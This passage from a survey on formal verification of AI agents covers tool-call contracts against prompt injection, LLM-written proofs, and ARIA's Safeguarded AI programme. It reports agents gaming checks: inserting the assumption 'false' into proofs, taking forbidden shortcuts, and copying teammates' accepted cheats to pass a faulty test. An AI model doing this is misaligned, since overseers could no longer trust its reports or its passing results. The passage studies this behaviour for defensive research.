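The guarantee covers only what the tests can check. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed in AgentDojo, 82% involved no malicious tool call. In some of these, for example, the attacker got the agent to write something harmful in its reply. In the rest, every argument to the tool call was a legitimate value. The test that compares values may also miss an attacker's text if the model rewrites it in its own words. For τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues left out all rules that depend on facts in the database.

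The checker must also receive an accurate record of every call. A language model helped write the contracts, so people had to inspect them for the same translation errors that occur in other temporal-logic formulas.

Two systems from 2025 run the formal check at other stages. According to Xiao and colleagues, VeriGuard has a language model write a policy as code and verifies that code before use. Agent-C calls a logical solver while the model is generating a tool call and steers the output word by word. Agent-C therefore needs control over the model's text generation, whereas ContrAgent needs access only to the calls. Agent-C also doesn't separate assumptions from guarantees, so it can't attribute a failure to the environment.

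### Programs with machine-checked proofs

A language model can also write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. A proof checker such as Lean or Rocq examines every step, so users don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

Language models now do well on small verification tasks. In DafnyBench, a model must restore missing hints so that a verifier accepts a given program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model solved about 89% of the tasks. VeriSoftBench consists of Lean proofs from software projects. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100 of 100 tasks from this benchmark.

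Whole systems are harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 software repositories with fixed specifications and had them write both the code and the proofs. Within 90 minutes per repository, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 repositories. Most of the missing proofs needed an invariant (a property that every step of the program preserves) that several parts of the repository had to share. In five cases, an agent swapped an efficient but hard-to-verify algorithm for a simpler, slower one. In November tests for *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of 70 properties of the designs of 12 real systems.

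The largest application so far is OSS-Verify, from Anthropic and the company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). For comparison, experts spent about twenty person-years verifying one small operating-system kernel, seL4.

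*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how OSS-Verify obtains its specifications. Many libraries come with a fuzz harness, a short program that calls the library with random data to find crashes. OSS-Verify turns each harness into a theorem that, for every input below 64 megabytes, the program ends normally and without memory errors. Claude then tries to prove it. If Claude finds a bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the new version. The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs.

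### When the proof misses the point

A harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, so the proof doesn't cover other sequences. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a function that reads from a block of data but limits each request to the size of the whole block instead of the part that remains. If the block has 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so the proof misses this bug even though the theorem is true.

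In synthesis terms, the harness is an environment model that includes too few behaviours. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that can make any legal sequence of calls, with LTL formulas to exclude illegal sequences, such as those that read from a closed file. They published such harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges. Proofs with these harnesses are harder because they must cover call sequences of any length.

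A verifier may also accept a program that has almost nothing to prove. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method with Claude Opus 4.7 on simple Python tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, a formula the result must satisfy. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification. A postcondition can be meaningful without this reference, so 1.9% is not the share of useful proofs.

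Vempaty and colleagues' own method requires the reference, yet 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks and 14.8% on another. A verified program can still be wrong if, for example, the specification for finding the largest number in a list only requires a result of at least 0. A program that always returns 0 meets that specification, but the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

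The tools around the proof can have errors too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that executes Lean programs. The correctness proof for a verified compression library had relied on the assumption that this runtime was correct. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had agents build verified checkers for the answers of automated solvers, and found errors in five solvers and three existing proof checkers. Philipp's system also stops the agents that write the code from changing a specification after its review, though Philipp notes that this protects wrong specifications too.

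### A proof about code is not a proof about its author

Suppose an agent writes the pump controller for the tank and proves that the level stays between 1 and 3. The proof covers every sequence of draws for as long as this program runs, but not what the agent does next, such as replacing the program, switching off the gauge or writing a faulty controller for another tank. Each new program needs its own proof, and actions that aren't programs need some other check.

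A valid proof is not evidence that the agent was trying to solve the task honestly. In Vero, the grader rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's unfinished specifications because the agent had used forbidden shortcuts. Philipp cites a model that learned to insert the assumption "false", from which any statement follows. Proofs that pass such checks are sound because the checks are strict, and they would be sound even if a dishonest agent had written them.

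A proof about the program covers the whole system's behaviour only if the program makes every decision. If the agent writes the pump controller, hands it over and has no further access to the tank, the proof covers everything that can happen there, provided the model is correct and the gauge is accurate.

### When agents see each other cheat

Most tests of language models examine one agent at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows that the results may not hold for teams. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agent sessions, each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade treating the test's inputs specially and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test, for example by returning the expected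 wrong answer for that one input.

In formal terms, the instructions and the tests were together unrealizable. A synthesis algorithm would report this, and so did the honest agents.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' programs. An automatic check had labelled each program "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a cheating program labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest programs.

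These figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments. To test other models, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% rate with no cheat in view is much higher than 7%, apparently because the team instructions added a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With this sentence alone, 30 of 68 single agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

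Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. A teammate's warning reduced cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label, but 82% of warned agents still cheated when the record showed the cheat as accepted. In networks of 256 agents where cheats had no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

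Suppose an engineer tests one agent, measures a cheating rate of 7% and plans a team of 16. If the agents were independent, about one would cheat. If all 16 see an accepted cheat and 94% follow it, about 15 will. The solo test supports a guarantee only under the assumption that the agent sees no accepted cheat, and the team can break that assumption. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

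A checker's guarantee composes better because it holds regardless of what the agent has read. ContrAgent could stop every agent in a team from changing the test file, but it would treat a program that returns one suspicious answer as an ordinary file. To catch such a program, the team needs a correct specification of it or, as Vaid suggests, hidden tests that it must pass before it is recorded as accepted.

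### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world rather than about single actions or programs. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

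The main objection is that the proof holds only for the world model, which may be incomplete. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall bound is then about 1%, and a better proof would hardly improve it. Seshia, a co-author of the proposal, had previously doubted that anyone could list all the variables in the environment of a car in traffic.

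Supporters can reply that the model doesn't have to be exact, because it can allow a range of probabilities where nobody knows the right one. A monitor can also compare the model with what happens and switch to a simple backup controller if the two differ. But a model that is too cautious can make the specification unrealizable, as with the tank, and a monitor may react too late, as with the satellite.

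Critics also doubt that anyone can specify safety. Engineers can write down the permitted voltages in a power grid, but nobody has a formula for "do not manipulate the user". One reply is to use the framework only where a specification exists. Another is to define harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing, although somebody must still decide which outcomes count as harmful. These replies make the approach plausible for power grids, supply chains and software, but not for a general-purpose assistant.

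Even a sound guarantee helps only if developers use it. An unverified system may be cheaper and more versatile, so supporters of the framework also need agreement that powerful AI must be verified.

### The change of course at ARIA

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put this idea into practice in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's page *Safeguarded AI*. In early 2024, ARIA planned to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its proposals.

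In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said the programme had cancelled a competition for teams to train specialised AI systems because general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work towards tools for modelling and proof.

In 2026, ARIA dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It said that progress in AI had refuted one of the programme's hypotheses, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who became an adviser.

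In the new thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme will instead help society withstand the effects of AI. The plan is for many AI agents to produce verified software and hardware with an open set of tools. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

In the thesis, Ammann accepts part of the critics' case. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust in the results depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so Ammann plans tools that help people write and examine them. Ammann also leaves open how much the agents can contribute, which depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

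### The Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a similar July 2026 assessment of the whole field, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It treats synthesis with guarantees as part of the quantitative verification of safety properties. It concludes that current methods are impractical for the most advanced AI systems and can't give strong assurances about their behaviour.

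They still recommend the research, but most of their proposals concern things smaller than the model. Researchers could prove properties of AI-written code, of the software around a model, or of the measures that contain it. They could also convert learned algorithms into readable code, develop verifiable models of how AI affects its environment, and build systems from small verified components.

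Casper and Mindermann warn that a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. Research on multi-agent learning has produced methods that help agents cooperate more reliably, but developers have not yet applied them to the most advanced models.
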